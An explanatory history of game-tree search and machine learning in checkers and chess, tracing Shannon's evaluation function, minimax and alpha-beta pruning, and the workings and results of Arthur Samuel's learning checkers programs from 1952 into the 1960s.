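# Game-tree search and machine learning in board games, from Samuel's checkers player to the present

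## What search and learning each do in a game-playing program

Most strong programs for two-player games such as checkers, chess, Othello and Go have two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search works through the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on as far as time allows. The evaluation then assigns a number to each position where the search stopped. Programmers can write the evaluation themselves, using what good players know about the game, or have the program learn part of it from its own games or from published games between masters.

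Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a learning program for checkers (draughts, in Britain) in the 1950s. Later systems depend on several of its ideas, but it never reached master strength, and into the 1990s the strongest checkers and chess programs relied on fast search and evaluation rules set by people. Learning lagged, and caught up in some games long before others, largely because of what search and learning each contribute and how much computing time each takes.

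### The game tree, the evaluation function and minimax

The legal moves from a position lead to new positions, each with its own legal moves, and together these form the game tree. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two ply. Chess and checkers involve no chance or hidden information. Every position is therefore a win, a draw or a loss with correct play, and a program could in principle determine which by following every line to the end of the game and working back.

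A chess program cannot search every line of play to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon calculated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that handled one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Checkers is smaller but still too large to search completely. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a complete exploration would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move.

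Claude Shannon, then a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed that the program stop after a few ply and estimate. The formula that makes the estimate is the evaluation function. His example for chess has the form

f(P) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each feature x is White's count of something minus Black's count of the same thing, and its weight w is the number of points one unit is worth. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, more than everything else could add up to, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn takes half a point from its side's total, and each legal move adds a tenth. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has two isolated pawns to Black's none, and five fewer legal moves. The score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the formula puts Black ahead by half a point despite White's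 extra pawn. Samuel's checkers program also evaluated positions with a sum of features multiplied by weights.

Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from such scores. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black will pick the reply that scores lowest for White. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and can count on +1. Some of the nine positions may score much higher, but White reaches them only if Black errs. In a deeper tree, the program works level by level from the bottom up, taking the minimum when Black is to move and the maximum when White is.

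Search and evaluation can substitute for each other. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple test evaluates any position exactly. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are one such position. A program that uses this test plays perfectly while looking only one ply ahead. A checkers program that could search every line to the end would need almost no evaluation. As Samuel remarked, it would only have to check whether it was still in the game. Nobody has found a formula like Nim's for chess or checkers, so practical programs make up for a crude evaluation with as much search as their speed permits.

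### Alpha-beta pruning

Plain minimax examines every line down to the chosen depth, and much of that work is unnecessary. The standard way to avoid it is alpha-beta pruning, which Shannon's nine positions illustrate. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to White's first move and found that the move guarantees White at least +1. The first reply it examines to White's second move scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse after that move, whatever the other two replies score, so the program rejects it without examining them. It rejects the third move in the same way, after the first reply scores −6. The program has evaluated five of the nine positions and chosen the same move, with the same score, as plain minimax would.

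In a larger tree, the program keeps track of two scores, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score that the player choosing the move can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit that player. Once the program can tell that a position's score lies outside the range between alpha and beta, it stops examining the position, because the position cannot affect the final choice. The method always returns the same move as full minimax and does not rely on guesses about which lines are good.

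Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, a memo from the artificial intelligence project at MIT, set out how much this can save, in a theorem they credited to Levin. With b legal moves in every position and a depth of n ply, minimax evaluates bⁿ final positions. Alpha-beta at its best evaluates only 2b^(n/2) − 1, when n is even. The formula follows from the two things that the program has to establish:

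- White can get at least a certain score. This takes one good White move at each of White's turns but every possible Black reply, which makes b choices at half the levels and b^(n/2) final positions.
- White can get no more than that score. This takes every White move but only one good Black reply to each, which makes another b^(n/2).

The two sets share the position reached when both sides play their best. The −1 keeps it from being counted twice. With three moves per position and 4 ply, the count falls from 81 to 17.

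*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's 1967 paper, gives an example with 8 moves per position and a search depth of 10 ply. Full minimax must evaluate 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 positions, which would have taken his machine over 1,000 hours. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering needs only 2 × 8⁵ − 1 = 65,535, which would have taken about five minutes. This in effect reduces the number of moves per position from 8 to 2.83, the square root of 8, so the program can search nearly twice as deep in the same time.

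How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried White's moves in Shannon's tree from worst to best, it would have evaluated all nine positions. A program that had the perfect order would not need to search, so programs guess the order, for instance from a shallow preliminary search. Samuel reported that the real average in checkers was about 6 moves per position, because players must capture when they can. Alpha-beta alone reduced the effective number to about 4, and his best ordering reduced it to 2.6. Over 10 ply, those figures give roughly 60 million, 1 million and 14,000 positions.

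Programmers later became very good at guessing which move to try first. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) reports measurements from tournament programs for checkers, Othello and chess. Where one move was enough to cut off the search of a position, the first move tried did so over 90 to 95% of the time in the more deeply searched parts of the tree. Near the ends of the lines, where most of the positions are, the rate was about 90% for the checkers and chess programs and 75% for the Othello program. Different orders of the same moves often reach the same position, and using stored results to recognise these repeats shrank the smallest possible chess tree by a factor of 4 at 9 ply and the checkers tree by a factor of 9 at 15 ply. Published figures for chess programs put their search trees within 1.2 to 2.2 times the usual theoretical minimum, but Plaat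 and colleagues argued that the true minimum was lower, because an untried move might have produced the same cutoff with less work.

Such a search can reach much deeper in some games than in others. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and Othello about 10. Checkers has about 8 when no capture is available, but the 1994 measurements, which included positions with captures, found an average of only 3. At 35 moves per position, a perfectly ordered search to 10 ply needs 105 million evaluations, about 1,600 times as many as in Samuel's example.

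### Full-width and selective search

Shannon distinguished two strategies, and the debate over which was better lasted decades. A "type A" program considers every legal move to a set depth, an approach now called full-width or brute-force search. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking ahead three moves by each side would take about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at an optimistic one microsecond per evaluation. But his scheme had no alpha-beta pruning, so type A looked less promising than it was. With pruning, perfect move ordering and 30 moves per position, the same six-ply search takes about 54,000 evaluations, or about 0.05 seconds at that speed.

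Shannon also criticized where such a program stops searching. If the last ply of a line is White's capture of a queen, the evaluation credits White with a queen, even though Black is about to take one back. He wanted the program to continue searching until the position was quiet, with no exchange in progress.

Shannon's "type B" strategy extended the search along unquiet lines and also added selection, in which a second function would judge whether each move was worth exploring at all. He modeled the strategy on human practice. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in the case that Shannon reproduced, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. A program can extend unquiet lines without using selection. Selection is the riskier part because it discards moves that look poor, without the proof of irrelevance that alpha-beta requires.

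Pruning moves after a shallow preliminary search can discard good ones. In checkers, players often give up a piece in order to win it back, with advantage, a few moves later. A preliminary search that ends before the recapture scores the sacrifice as a plain loss, so the program may discard the best move. Samuel used this sort of pruning in his later program and tried several elaborate remedies, but he dropped them because they took too much computing time. He also pointed out that the danger is unavoidable in principle, because if a shallow look at a position always gave the same result as a deeper one, there would be no reason to look ahead.

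### Where learning can enter

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that it could not learn, so the program would repeat its mistakes until somebody rewrote it. He suggested that a higher-level program might change the terms and coefficients of the evaluation based on game results, but he thought the methods being considered at the time were impractical. Samuel had a version of this working by the end of the 1950s.

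Samuel's learning program also searched at least three ply ahead, continuing further where captures were pending, up to a limit of 20 ply, and chose its move by minimax. For most of the history, the disagreement is about whether people or a learning procedure should set the evaluation used in the search. The phrase "search versus learning" is therefore misleading if it suggests two separate kinds of program.

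Learning has other uses, the simplest of which is remembering positions. Samuel's program stored positions from its games together with the scores it had computed for them by search. If a stored score came from a three-ply search, and the position turns up at the end of a new three-ply search, the program gets the benefit of a six-ply search while searching only three. This adds depth, at least in positions like those the program has encountered before, without changing the evaluation function.

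Shannon had in mind a program that would set the weights. People supply the features, and the program adjusts how much each one counts. His own figures of 0.5 for weak pawns and 0.1 for mobility were rough estimates, and he wrote that such values should be determined by experiment. A program can also learn how features combine, because a weakness that hardly matters in one position may be fatal in another, and a weighted sum cannot express this.

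Inventing the features is much harder. By 1967 Samuel was using about twenty-seven of them, all devised by people, and he reported no progress in getting the program to generate new ones. He had consulted some of the world's best checkers players and found that they couldn't put their knowledge into words, or at least not into words he could turn into a program. A fixed list of features limits what a learning procedure can achieve, however well it sets the weights.

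Finally, a program might learn which moves to search, either to order them better for alpha-beta or to decide which to leave out. Samuel noted that he was doing this learning himself, adjusting the pruning rules as he came to understand them better, and that there was no practical way to have the computer do it. Go programs eventually learned which moves to search with neural networks. They used a different search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines instead of covering all of them to a set depth.

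### The price of a better evaluation

The more time a program takes to evaluate each position, the fewer positions it can search. How much depth it loses depends on the effective number of moves per position, which is the factor by which each further ply multiplies the work. In Samuel's checkers program this factor was about 2.6, so if evaluation takes up most of the running time, a function that is 2.6 times slower reduces the search depth by one ply. In chess with perfect move ordering the factor is about 6, the square root of 35, so evaluation can be about six times slower for the same loss of depth. An evaluation function a hundred times slower would reduce the depth by nearly five ply in checkers and by between two and three in chess.

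A richer evaluation takes time that could go to deeper search, so it has to improve play by more than the lost depth would have. This was hard to achieve because experiments pointed to a strong link between depth and playing strength, as Plaat and colleagues noted. A program can still learn new weights for an existing formula without losing depth, since multiplying by a learned weight takes no longer than multiplying by one set by hand. New features and neural networks do take extra time at every position, and Samuel's machine evaluated only about 220 positions a second, or 66,000 in five minutes.

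## How Samuel's checkers player learned, 1952 to 1959

Samuel had a checkers program running on an IBM 701 in 1952, and he rewrote it for the larger and faster IBM 704 in 1954. In 1955 he completed the first version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television on February 24, 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and predicted that it would raise the company's stock fifteen points. The stock rose that much, according to the checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, whose account the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints.

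In 1959 Samuel published the results of testing two methods of learning separately. Rote learning only stored positions with their scores, while learning by generalization only changed the evaluation function. Both brought the program to amateur strength, but each was weak in the parts of the game where the other was strong.

### Choosing a problem and an approach

Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him put more of his effort into the learning. He also wanted a game with no known procedure that guaranteed success. It needed definite rules, a definite goal, and at least one known measure of progress towards that goal, which in checkers is the number of pieces on each side. He wanted existing knowledge to test the program against, and a game familiar to many people so that they could follow what the program was doing. He added that games against people would help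 convince those who did not believe that machines could learn.

Samuel saw two ways to build a learning machine. The first, which he called the neural-net approach, was to train a randomly connected network of switches by reward and punishment. This might one day produce a machine that could learn anything. The second was to write a highly organized program that could learn only certain things and would have to be rewritten for each new application. Samuel chose the second because it was much more efficient and could work on the computers of the day, while the networks that people could build or simulate were tiny compared with those of animals. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. Samuel thought the comparison didn't extend to the random networks of the 1950s, because a flatworm's nervous system is much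 more organized than they were.

Samuel's 1959 paper does not contain the phrase "without being explicitly programmed", although reference works often credit him, with that date, with defining machine learning as the study of how computers can learn in this way. The nearest passage is about saving labor. Programmers had to spell out every step of a solution, and Samuel wrote that learning from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". The definition also fits his checkers player poorly, because he programmed the rules, the search and the features, and told the program that having more pieces than the opponent was good. The program learned which of the other features to use, how much each should count, and whether each was good or bad.

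### How the basic player searched

An IBM 704 word had 36 bits and a checkerboard has 32 playing squares, so Samuel could record a set of pieces in one word, with a 1 for each occupied square. He numbered the squares so that a diagonal step forward and to the right always raised the number by 4. To find every piece that could take such a step, the program shifted the word for the empty squares by four places and kept the 1s that lined up with its own pieces. This took four instructions, however many pieces there were.

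The program decided how far to follow each line by these rules:

- At 3 ply, the program stopped and evaluated the position unless the last move was a capture, the next move would be one, or a player could offer an exchange.
- At 4 ply, it stopped unless the next move would be a capture or a player could offer an exchange.
- From 5 ply on, it continued only if the next move would be a capture.
- From 11 ply on, it stopped even then if one side was ahead by more than two kings.
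- At 20 ply, it ran out of memory for the line, so it stopped and adjusted the score for any capture still to come.

This largely met Shannon's demand that a program evaluate only quiet positions. It also took little computation, because captures are compulsory and so lines full of them have few branches.

The program evaluated a position using a weighted sum of features, and tested separately whether a side had no legal move and had therefore lost. The most important feature in the sum was piece advantage, with kings and ordinary men valued in the ratio of three to two. Samuel arranged the calculation so that the program would seek even trades when ahead and avoid them when behind.

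The machine took 1.5 milliseconds to make a move. Evaluating the resulting position took another 2.4 milliseconds with the four terms Samuel used for rote learning, or 7.5 milliseconds with the sixteen he used for generalization. At his usual limit of about 30 seconds a move, the program could therefore examine at most about 7,700 positions with four terms and 3,300 with sixteen. Using sixteen terms reduced the number of positions by more than half, but the search depth by less than one ply.

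Samuel's 1959 paper neither describes nor names alpha-beta pruning, though some later accounts treat it as an early source for the method. The program may still have used it. Samuel later told the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that it did, and that he had left it out of the paper because he had not realized its importance. In 1967 Samuel also listed inadequate pruning procedures among the earlier program's defects, which implies that it pruned somehow. The published timings do not settle the matter, because with eight moves per position, a plain three-ply search ends in 512 positions and takes about five seconds with sixteen terms, which leaves time to follow the captures without any pruning.

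### Rote learning

Rote learning needed a fixed evaluation function, because a stored score is useful only if the program would still score the position the same way. Samuel tested several functions by having the program follow published games between masters. At each position he counted the legal moves the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated above (H), and measured the agreement as (L − H)/(L + H). The worst function scored 0.2. The best scored about 0.6, which means the program rated about four-fifths of the alternatives below the master's move. It used piece advantage, mobility, the number of squares a player could enter only by losing a piece, and a combination of center control and how far the pieces had advanced.

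The program stored only the positions that arose in the game itself, each with the score from its search. When a later three-ply search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which gave that line an effective depth of six ply. The program then saved the starting position of that search with its improved score. If a search in a later game ended at that position, the effective depth of the line would be nine ply.

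Several early attempts at learning failed because nothing in the scoring led the program to finish a won game. Samuel gave the example of two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Once the program has stored all these positions as wins, every move leads to another stored win, and it may wander among them indefinitely. He solved this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each ply that the program carried it back up the tree. If a win is worth 100 points and loses one point per ply, a win three ply away scores 97 and a win seven ply away scores 93, so the program takes the quicker win. When it is losing, the same scores are negative, and it takes the slower loss at −93 over the quicker one at −97. Samuel called this a sense of direction, and he thought it very important even for a program that did not learn.

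Samuel also had to limit how much the program stored. It recorded every position as though Black were to move, which nearly halved the number of positions. When only kings were left on the board, it treated mirror-image positions as the same. It kept the positions on magnetic tape, in roughly the order it would need them during a game.

Samuel modeled the program's forgetting on human memory. Each stored position had an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves, when the program merged its new positions with those on tape. The program halved a position's age each time it used the position, and deleted the position if its age reached a maximum. Positions that never came up again were therefore soon deleted, while those used several times in succession lasted a long time. If a group of positions still grew too large, the program deleted the ones whose scores came from the shallowest searches.

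The program trained against itself and many people, including several checkers masters, and followed many published games, some of them endgames. It learned to play very good openings and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game improved little. Samuel rated it "a rather better-than-average novice, but definitely not" an expert.

By then the tape held about 53,000 positions. Samuel estimated, from how often the program found a stored position useful, that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game significantly. That many positions would fill about four million machine words, at an average of 3.8 words each, and he thought the IBM 704 could work effectively with roughly one million. The program would also have had to play an inordinate number of games to collect them, although he noted that this would probably take less time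 than a master spends learning the game.

### Learning by generalization

An evaluation function takes up very little memory and applies to positions the program has never encountered. For his second method, Samuel gave the program a list of 38 possible terms, of which it used 16 at a time. Most were simple counts, such as the number of kings on central squares or the number of men with only empty squares around them. He borrowed some of the terms loosely from expert players and found others more or less by accident. The program computed piece advantage separately, and the learning procedure could not change it.

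Each remaining term combined two simple ones. The program reduced each simple term to 0 or 1, usually according to its sign, and a combined term was 1 only when both simple terms had specified values, such as high mobility together with weak center control. This let the program represent some interactions that a sum of simple counts cannot. Pairing all 27 original simple terms would have required 1,404 combined terms (four for each of the 351 pairs), so Samuel tried only a few.

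After several failed attempts to have the program learn while playing both sides, Samuel split it into two players called Alpha and Beta. (The names have nothing to do with alpha-beta pruning.) Alpha changed its evaluation after every move, while Beta kept the same one for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's evaluation. If Beta won, the program gave Alpha a black mark, and after three it set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero.

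Samuel meant this reset to free Alpha from dead ends. He pictured learning as a climb towards the highest point in a landscape, where each location is a set of weights and its height is the strength of play. A program that takes only small steps uphill can get stuck on a lower peak, and a drastic change may get it off that peak.

Alpha had no measure of a position other than its own evaluation formula, so Samuel used search to find the formula's errors. A score obtained by looking several moves ahead is usually more reliable than one obtained by applying the same formula directly. Alpha saved the direct score of each position it faced. After it had moved and the opponent had replied, it searched from the new position and subtracted the old direct score from the new backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the formula had scored the old position too low,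 so the terms that had counted in the position's favor needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. If delta was negative, the reverse applied.

Alpha did not change the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation, a running average of how often the sign of the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. A match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1, and the update is

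new correlation = old correlation + (±1 − old correlation)/N

N is a rough count of how often the term has been used. It starts at 16, even for a new term, so that one lucky match cannot make the term look perfect. It doubles as the term accumulates uses and stops at 256, so that recent experience always has some influence.

The program then converted the correlations into coefficients, which were always powers of two. A negative correlation reversed the sign of the coefficient. Samuel's description of this step does not match the results he printed. Under his written rule, a term whose correlation is about 3.5 times smaller than the leading term's should get a coefficient 8 times smaller. In his table of the twelve leading terms after 42 games, the leading term has a correlation of 0.45 and a coefficient of 2¹⁸, while a term with a correlation of 0.13 has a coefficient of 2⁵, which is 8,192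 times smaller. All twelve entries fit a different rule, in which the exponent is proportional to the correlation.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the two sides have equal pieces and only two other terms are nonzero. Alpha leads by two units in kings on central squares, which has a coefficient of 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and trails by one unit in advancement, which has a coefficient of 2⁸ = 256. The direct score is 2 × 16,384 − 256 = 32,512. After Alpha's move and the reply, the search gives a score of 72,512, so delta is +40,000.

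The king term contributed positively and delta is positive, so their signs match. If N is 16 and the term's correlation was 0.36, it rises to 0.36 + (1 − 0.36)/16 = 0.40. The advancement term contributed negatively, so its sign does not match delta's, and its correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125. The leading term, with a correlation of 0.45 and a coefficient of 2¹⁸, was zero in this position and does not change.

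Under the rule that fits Samuel's table, this one move raises the king term's exponent from 14 to 16, which quadruples its weight, and lowers the advancement term's exponent from 8 to 5, which cuts its weight to an eighth. With N at 256, the same move would have raised the king term's correlation by only 0.0025 and left its weight unchanged.

Samuel added several safeguards. The program ignored any delta below a minimum, normally the average size of the coefficients. It doubled the change in the correlations if the number of pieces had changed, and quadrupled it if delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. After changing the weights, it rescored the current position and saved the new score for the next comparison, because otherwise the next delta would partly measure the change in the weights. Samuel omitted this step at first, and the weights oscillated like an electrical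 circuit with a long delay in its feedback.

Alpha could also replace terms. After each move it put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, Alpha moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. It replaced a term every eight moves on average, so with 22 terms in reserve, a discarded term became active again after about 176 moves.

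### The two series of games

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weight. Samuel reported the results in groups of seven games:

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term (at least) | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | Improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable" |
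| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. Its results were worst in the last seven games, even though it was playing its best, because Beta had become a stronger opponent by adopting Alpha's successful evaluations. Wins against Beta are therefore a poor measure of absolute strength, and people made the assessments in the last column.

The learning was fast but unstable. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed, so a feature once counted as an advantage now counted as a disadvantage, or vice versa.

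Samuel identified several causes. Weak opponents misled the program. When an opponent blundered, delta was positive, and Alpha corrected its scoring as if it had underrated its earlier position. Samuel therefore limited the corrections for a positive delta to terms whose contributions had worked against the total score, while a negative delta still affected every term that had contributed. New terms were also entering too often and becoming dominant on little evidence, so he cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32.

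A harder problem was what researchers now call credit assignment, working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. In checkers a player may prepare for several moves before a spectacular capture. Delta stayed below the minimum during the preparation, so Alpha made no corrections then and credited only the position just before the capture. Samuel then had the program keep comparing the current score with that of the same earlier position until delta exceeded the minimum, and correct the terms for that earlier position. He admitted that this could instead credit a position that came too early. To reduce the risk, he replaced the earlier position's direct score with one from a very short search that followed any captures, which made the score more accurate and let him lower the minimum a little.

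Finally, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its evaluation, in case a single win had been luck.

Samuel chose the starting terms for the second series using the results of the first, but he did not carry over their weights. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. After 13 or 14 games it reversed many of the initial signs, which had been wrong, and the weights began to settle after 31 or 32 games. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, four of the five terms with the largest coefficients were combined terms, which suggests that interactions between features mattered. Another 20 games brought some significant changes but confirmed the general trend towards stability.

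The improvement from 16–12 to 18–4 is weaker evidence than it looks. Beta adopted Alpha's evaluation less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled adoption for some of the games, so Alpha faced a weaker opponent. Samuel said the figures were not strictly comparable. He also stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and judged them by the final position. Games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so most must have reached or come close to the limit, and many of the wins were probably decided by judging who was ahead.

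### What tied the scores to winning

Delta gave Alpha about 20 corrections per game, each tied to a particular position, while a program that learned only from the final result would get one piece of information per game and have to spread it over about 34 of its own moves. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, later called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, which trains an earlier prediction to agree with a later one.

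The University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a short teaching page, describes a program that played at championship level and rewarded or punished its coefficients according to whether it won or lost. Samuel's paper supports neither claim. The result of a game could change Alpha's weights only through the reset after three black marks. Alpha's regular corrections came from comparing its own scores with one another, and even the larger correction for an almost certain win relied on those scores.

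Scores can agree with each other and still have nothing to do with winning. Samuel described this problem in a footnote. He wrote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then get the same score, so delta would always be zero and the program would have nothing to correct. He believed that the fixed piece-advantage term prevented this. That term also defined the program's goal. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

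In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Andrew Barto agreed that Samuel's program could learn a useless evaluation, but they didn't think fixing the piece-advantage term was enough to prevent it. They argued that a sound method also has to connect the evaluation to the true value of positions, for instance by giving a fixed value to the end of the game, which Samuel's method didn't do. The fixed term made a useless evaluation less likely, but the program could still adjust its other weights until they canceled the effect of piece advantage.

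Sutton and Barto are right about the method in general. In Samuel's own program, an exact cancellation would have been difficult because none of the other terms he listed was a plain count of all the pieces. A partial cancellation was still possible, and the regular corrections would not have revealed it. Sutton and Barto also offered another explanation for the resets. Samuel thought the resets freed the program from minor peaks, but they may have freed it from evaluations that were consistent and had little to do with winning. His published results are compatible with both explanations.

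Even where the fixed term worked as intended, it tied the scores to piece advantage, which is a good but imperfect guide to winning. The program also could not identify which terms had caused an error, so it assigned credit or blame to all of them more or less indiscriminately and relied on the mistakes to average out. In an unpublished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel called the improvement from these gradual adjustments more "a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the procedure's merit.

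### What each method played well

The rote-learning program soon imitated masters in the opening. In the endgame it avoided most of the obvious traps, and it could usually win once it was a piece ahead. Its middle game was always poor. The program that learned by generalization never played conventionally and tended to open badly, but it soon had a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in the double corner, which requires a specific technique.

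Samuel attributed the difference to what each part of the game requires. Rote learning helps most when a move's result comes much later or when the player needs a specialized technique. Over many games, stored scores can carry a distant result back through the tree, and openings and simple endings recur often enough for the program to reuse the scores. The middle game has far too many possible positions to store, but the consequences of a move tend to appear sooner, so a general formula and a short search do well.

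Combining rote learning with generalization was difficult because every change in the evaluation made the stored scores out of date, and recomputing them all was impractical. Samuel suggested storing only the piece-advantage term at first and adding other terms once their weights had stayed the same for some time, perhaps three complete games. If one of these weights changed later, the program would delete that term and the less settled ones from its records. He also considered attaching a shortened version of the existing tape to the generalization program. He reported no tests of either idea.

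In 1959 Samuel emphasized the speed of learning, writing that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. That was a modest standard, since he later described himself as not a very good checkers player. In 1967 he described rote learning as very slow but continuous, and generalization as faster but soon reaching a plateau. He attributed the plateau to the list of terms that people had supplied. In 1959 he had already thought that further tests of this kind would yield little and that the next effort should go into having the program generate its own terms.

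## Samuel's later program, its matches and its reputation, 1961 to 1977

Samuel spent much of the 1960s trying to get past the plateau that learning by generalization had reached. By 1967 his program learned mainly from published master games, and its evaluation could account for interactions between features. It played much better than the 1959 version but still could not outplay masters. Many people nevertheless came to believe that it had beaten a master and that checkers was solved.

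In his 1967 paper, Samuel listed the five most glaring defects of the earlier program:

1. It had no effective way to generate new features.
2. Its evaluation simply added the features up, as if the value of each did not depend on the others.
3. It learned slowly.
4. Its rules for pruning lines and for deciding where to stop searching were inadequate.
5. It followed no strategy from one move to the next.

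Samuel reported no progress on the first defect and some progress on the other four. He overstated his progress on the fifth, because he tried only one remedy and dropped it after disappointing results.

### Dividing up the search time

The 1959 program followed every line to much the same depth unless captures were pending. The new one ranked the moves at each point with a short preliminary search and spent more time on the promising lines. Each line started with a fixed number of units and ended when they ran out. An ordinary move used four units and a capture used one, and moves that ranked second or third used correspondingly more. The program also discarded some moves outright, keeping all of them near the start of the search but only two or three at the greatest depths.

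Samuel borrowed another idea from good players, who often put a line aside, study a different one and come back. His program followed each possible first move for three ply, then extended the best-looking line two ply at a time, switching whenever another line looked better. This search only changed the order in which the main search examined moves, so it made alpha-beta pruning more effective without any risk of discarding a good move.

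Samuel could not tell how much each change helped, because testing each combination of settings would have taken a series of games. He tried only a few combinations and kept the one that seemed most reasonable. Checkers experts told him that the program still examined far more lines than it should, but when he pruned harder, it occasionally made obviously bad moves. He suggested that a program may need to examine more lines than a person does to make up for its weaker evaluation.

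### Signature tables

Samuel first tried to improve the weighted sum. It did somewhat better with separate weights for different phases of the game, which he defined by the number of pieces on the board. He started with three phases and later used six. He also found that five features were definitely too few, that increasing the number from 10 to 15 brought a barely discernible gain, and that going beyond 20 brought none. Sometimes a chance combination of many weak features even outweighed a more reliable one.

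The sum also still missed most interactions between features. To address this, Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, proposed what Samuel called signature tables. Each table lists every combination of values that a small group of features can take, with a separate score for each combination.

The five features in Samuel's example all concern the center of the board and the king row, where men become kings. One of them, GUARD, is +1 if only the player's side completely controls its back row, −1 if only the opponent does, and 0 if both do or neither does. The other four take the same three values, so the table has 3⁵ = 243 entries, one for each combination. To evaluate a position, the program computes the five values, for instance + − 0 − −, and looks up the score for that combination.

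The program needs to store only about half of these entries. If + − 0 − − is good for one side by some amount, then − + 0 + + is bad for it by the same amount. The 243 combinations consist of 121 such pairs and the combination of five zeros, which leaves 122 entries to store.

Griffith's first version used eight tables of five features and added up the eight scores. It captured interactions within each group of features but none between groups. Samuel then arranged the tables in three levels, so that the results of some tables became the inputs of others. One arrangement used 27 features:

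| Level | Tables | Inputs to each table | Entries in each table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | Three features, with 3, 5 and 7 possible values | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 |
| Second | 3 | Three first-level results, each rounded to 5 values | 5³ = 125 |
| Third | 1 | Three second-level results, each rounded to 7 values | 7³ = 343 |

The entry in the last table is the score of the position. The arrangement has 1,663 entries, and the program kept a separate set for each of the six phases. A single table for all 27 features would have needed 105⁹ entries, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The smaller arrangement loses detail because each first-level table can output only one of five values, however different the positions are.

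A later arrangement used 24 features in six groups of four. Each first-level table could then express interactions among four features, but most of the features could take only three values. Samuel did not know which features to group together. Grouping closely related features seemed sensible because the program could then learn how they interact. But if two features measured the same thing without his realizing it, grouping them would accomplish nothing, while separating them would let the program weigh that property against more of the others. His experiments to measure how the features depended on one another were inconclusive.

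Samuel also used the tables to try to give the program a strategy. Several masters had told him that its chief defect was treating every position as a new problem, while a good player will press the same advantage for several moves. He had the program find the most favorable and the most unfavorable groups of features after its most plausible move, and double the scores from both groups for the rest of that search. If the groups corresponded to strategic ideas, the program would tend to choose moves that served the same aims over several turns. The results were disappointing, which he blamed on how he had grouped the features.

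### Learning from master games

Samuel filled in the tables using what he called book learning. He had stored on magnetic tape about 250,000 positions from published master games. Most of the games were draws, and where one side had won he used only the winner's moves. For each position, the program compared the master's move with the other legal moves and adjusted its evaluation to favor the master's choice.

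Learning from book moves was much faster than learning from play. The program needed little or no search beyond following captures, so it could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in a game. Book moves also gave it an outside standard, which the 1959 method of comparing the program's own scores had lacked. The standard was imperfect because the program treated the book move as the only correct one even when another was just as good, but Samuel expected such errors to matter little over enough moves.

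For the weighted sum, the program calculated each weight directly. It counted the alternatives that gave a feature a lower value than the book move did (L) and those that gave it a higher value (H), and set the weight to

C = (L − H)/(L + H)

A feature's weight would be +1 if master moves always left it higher than the alternatives did, and near 0 if it was unrelated to the masters' choices. After about 150,000 book moves, the weight of GUARD was 0.33 in the first phase of the game and 0.81 in the fifth, which shows why separate phases helped.

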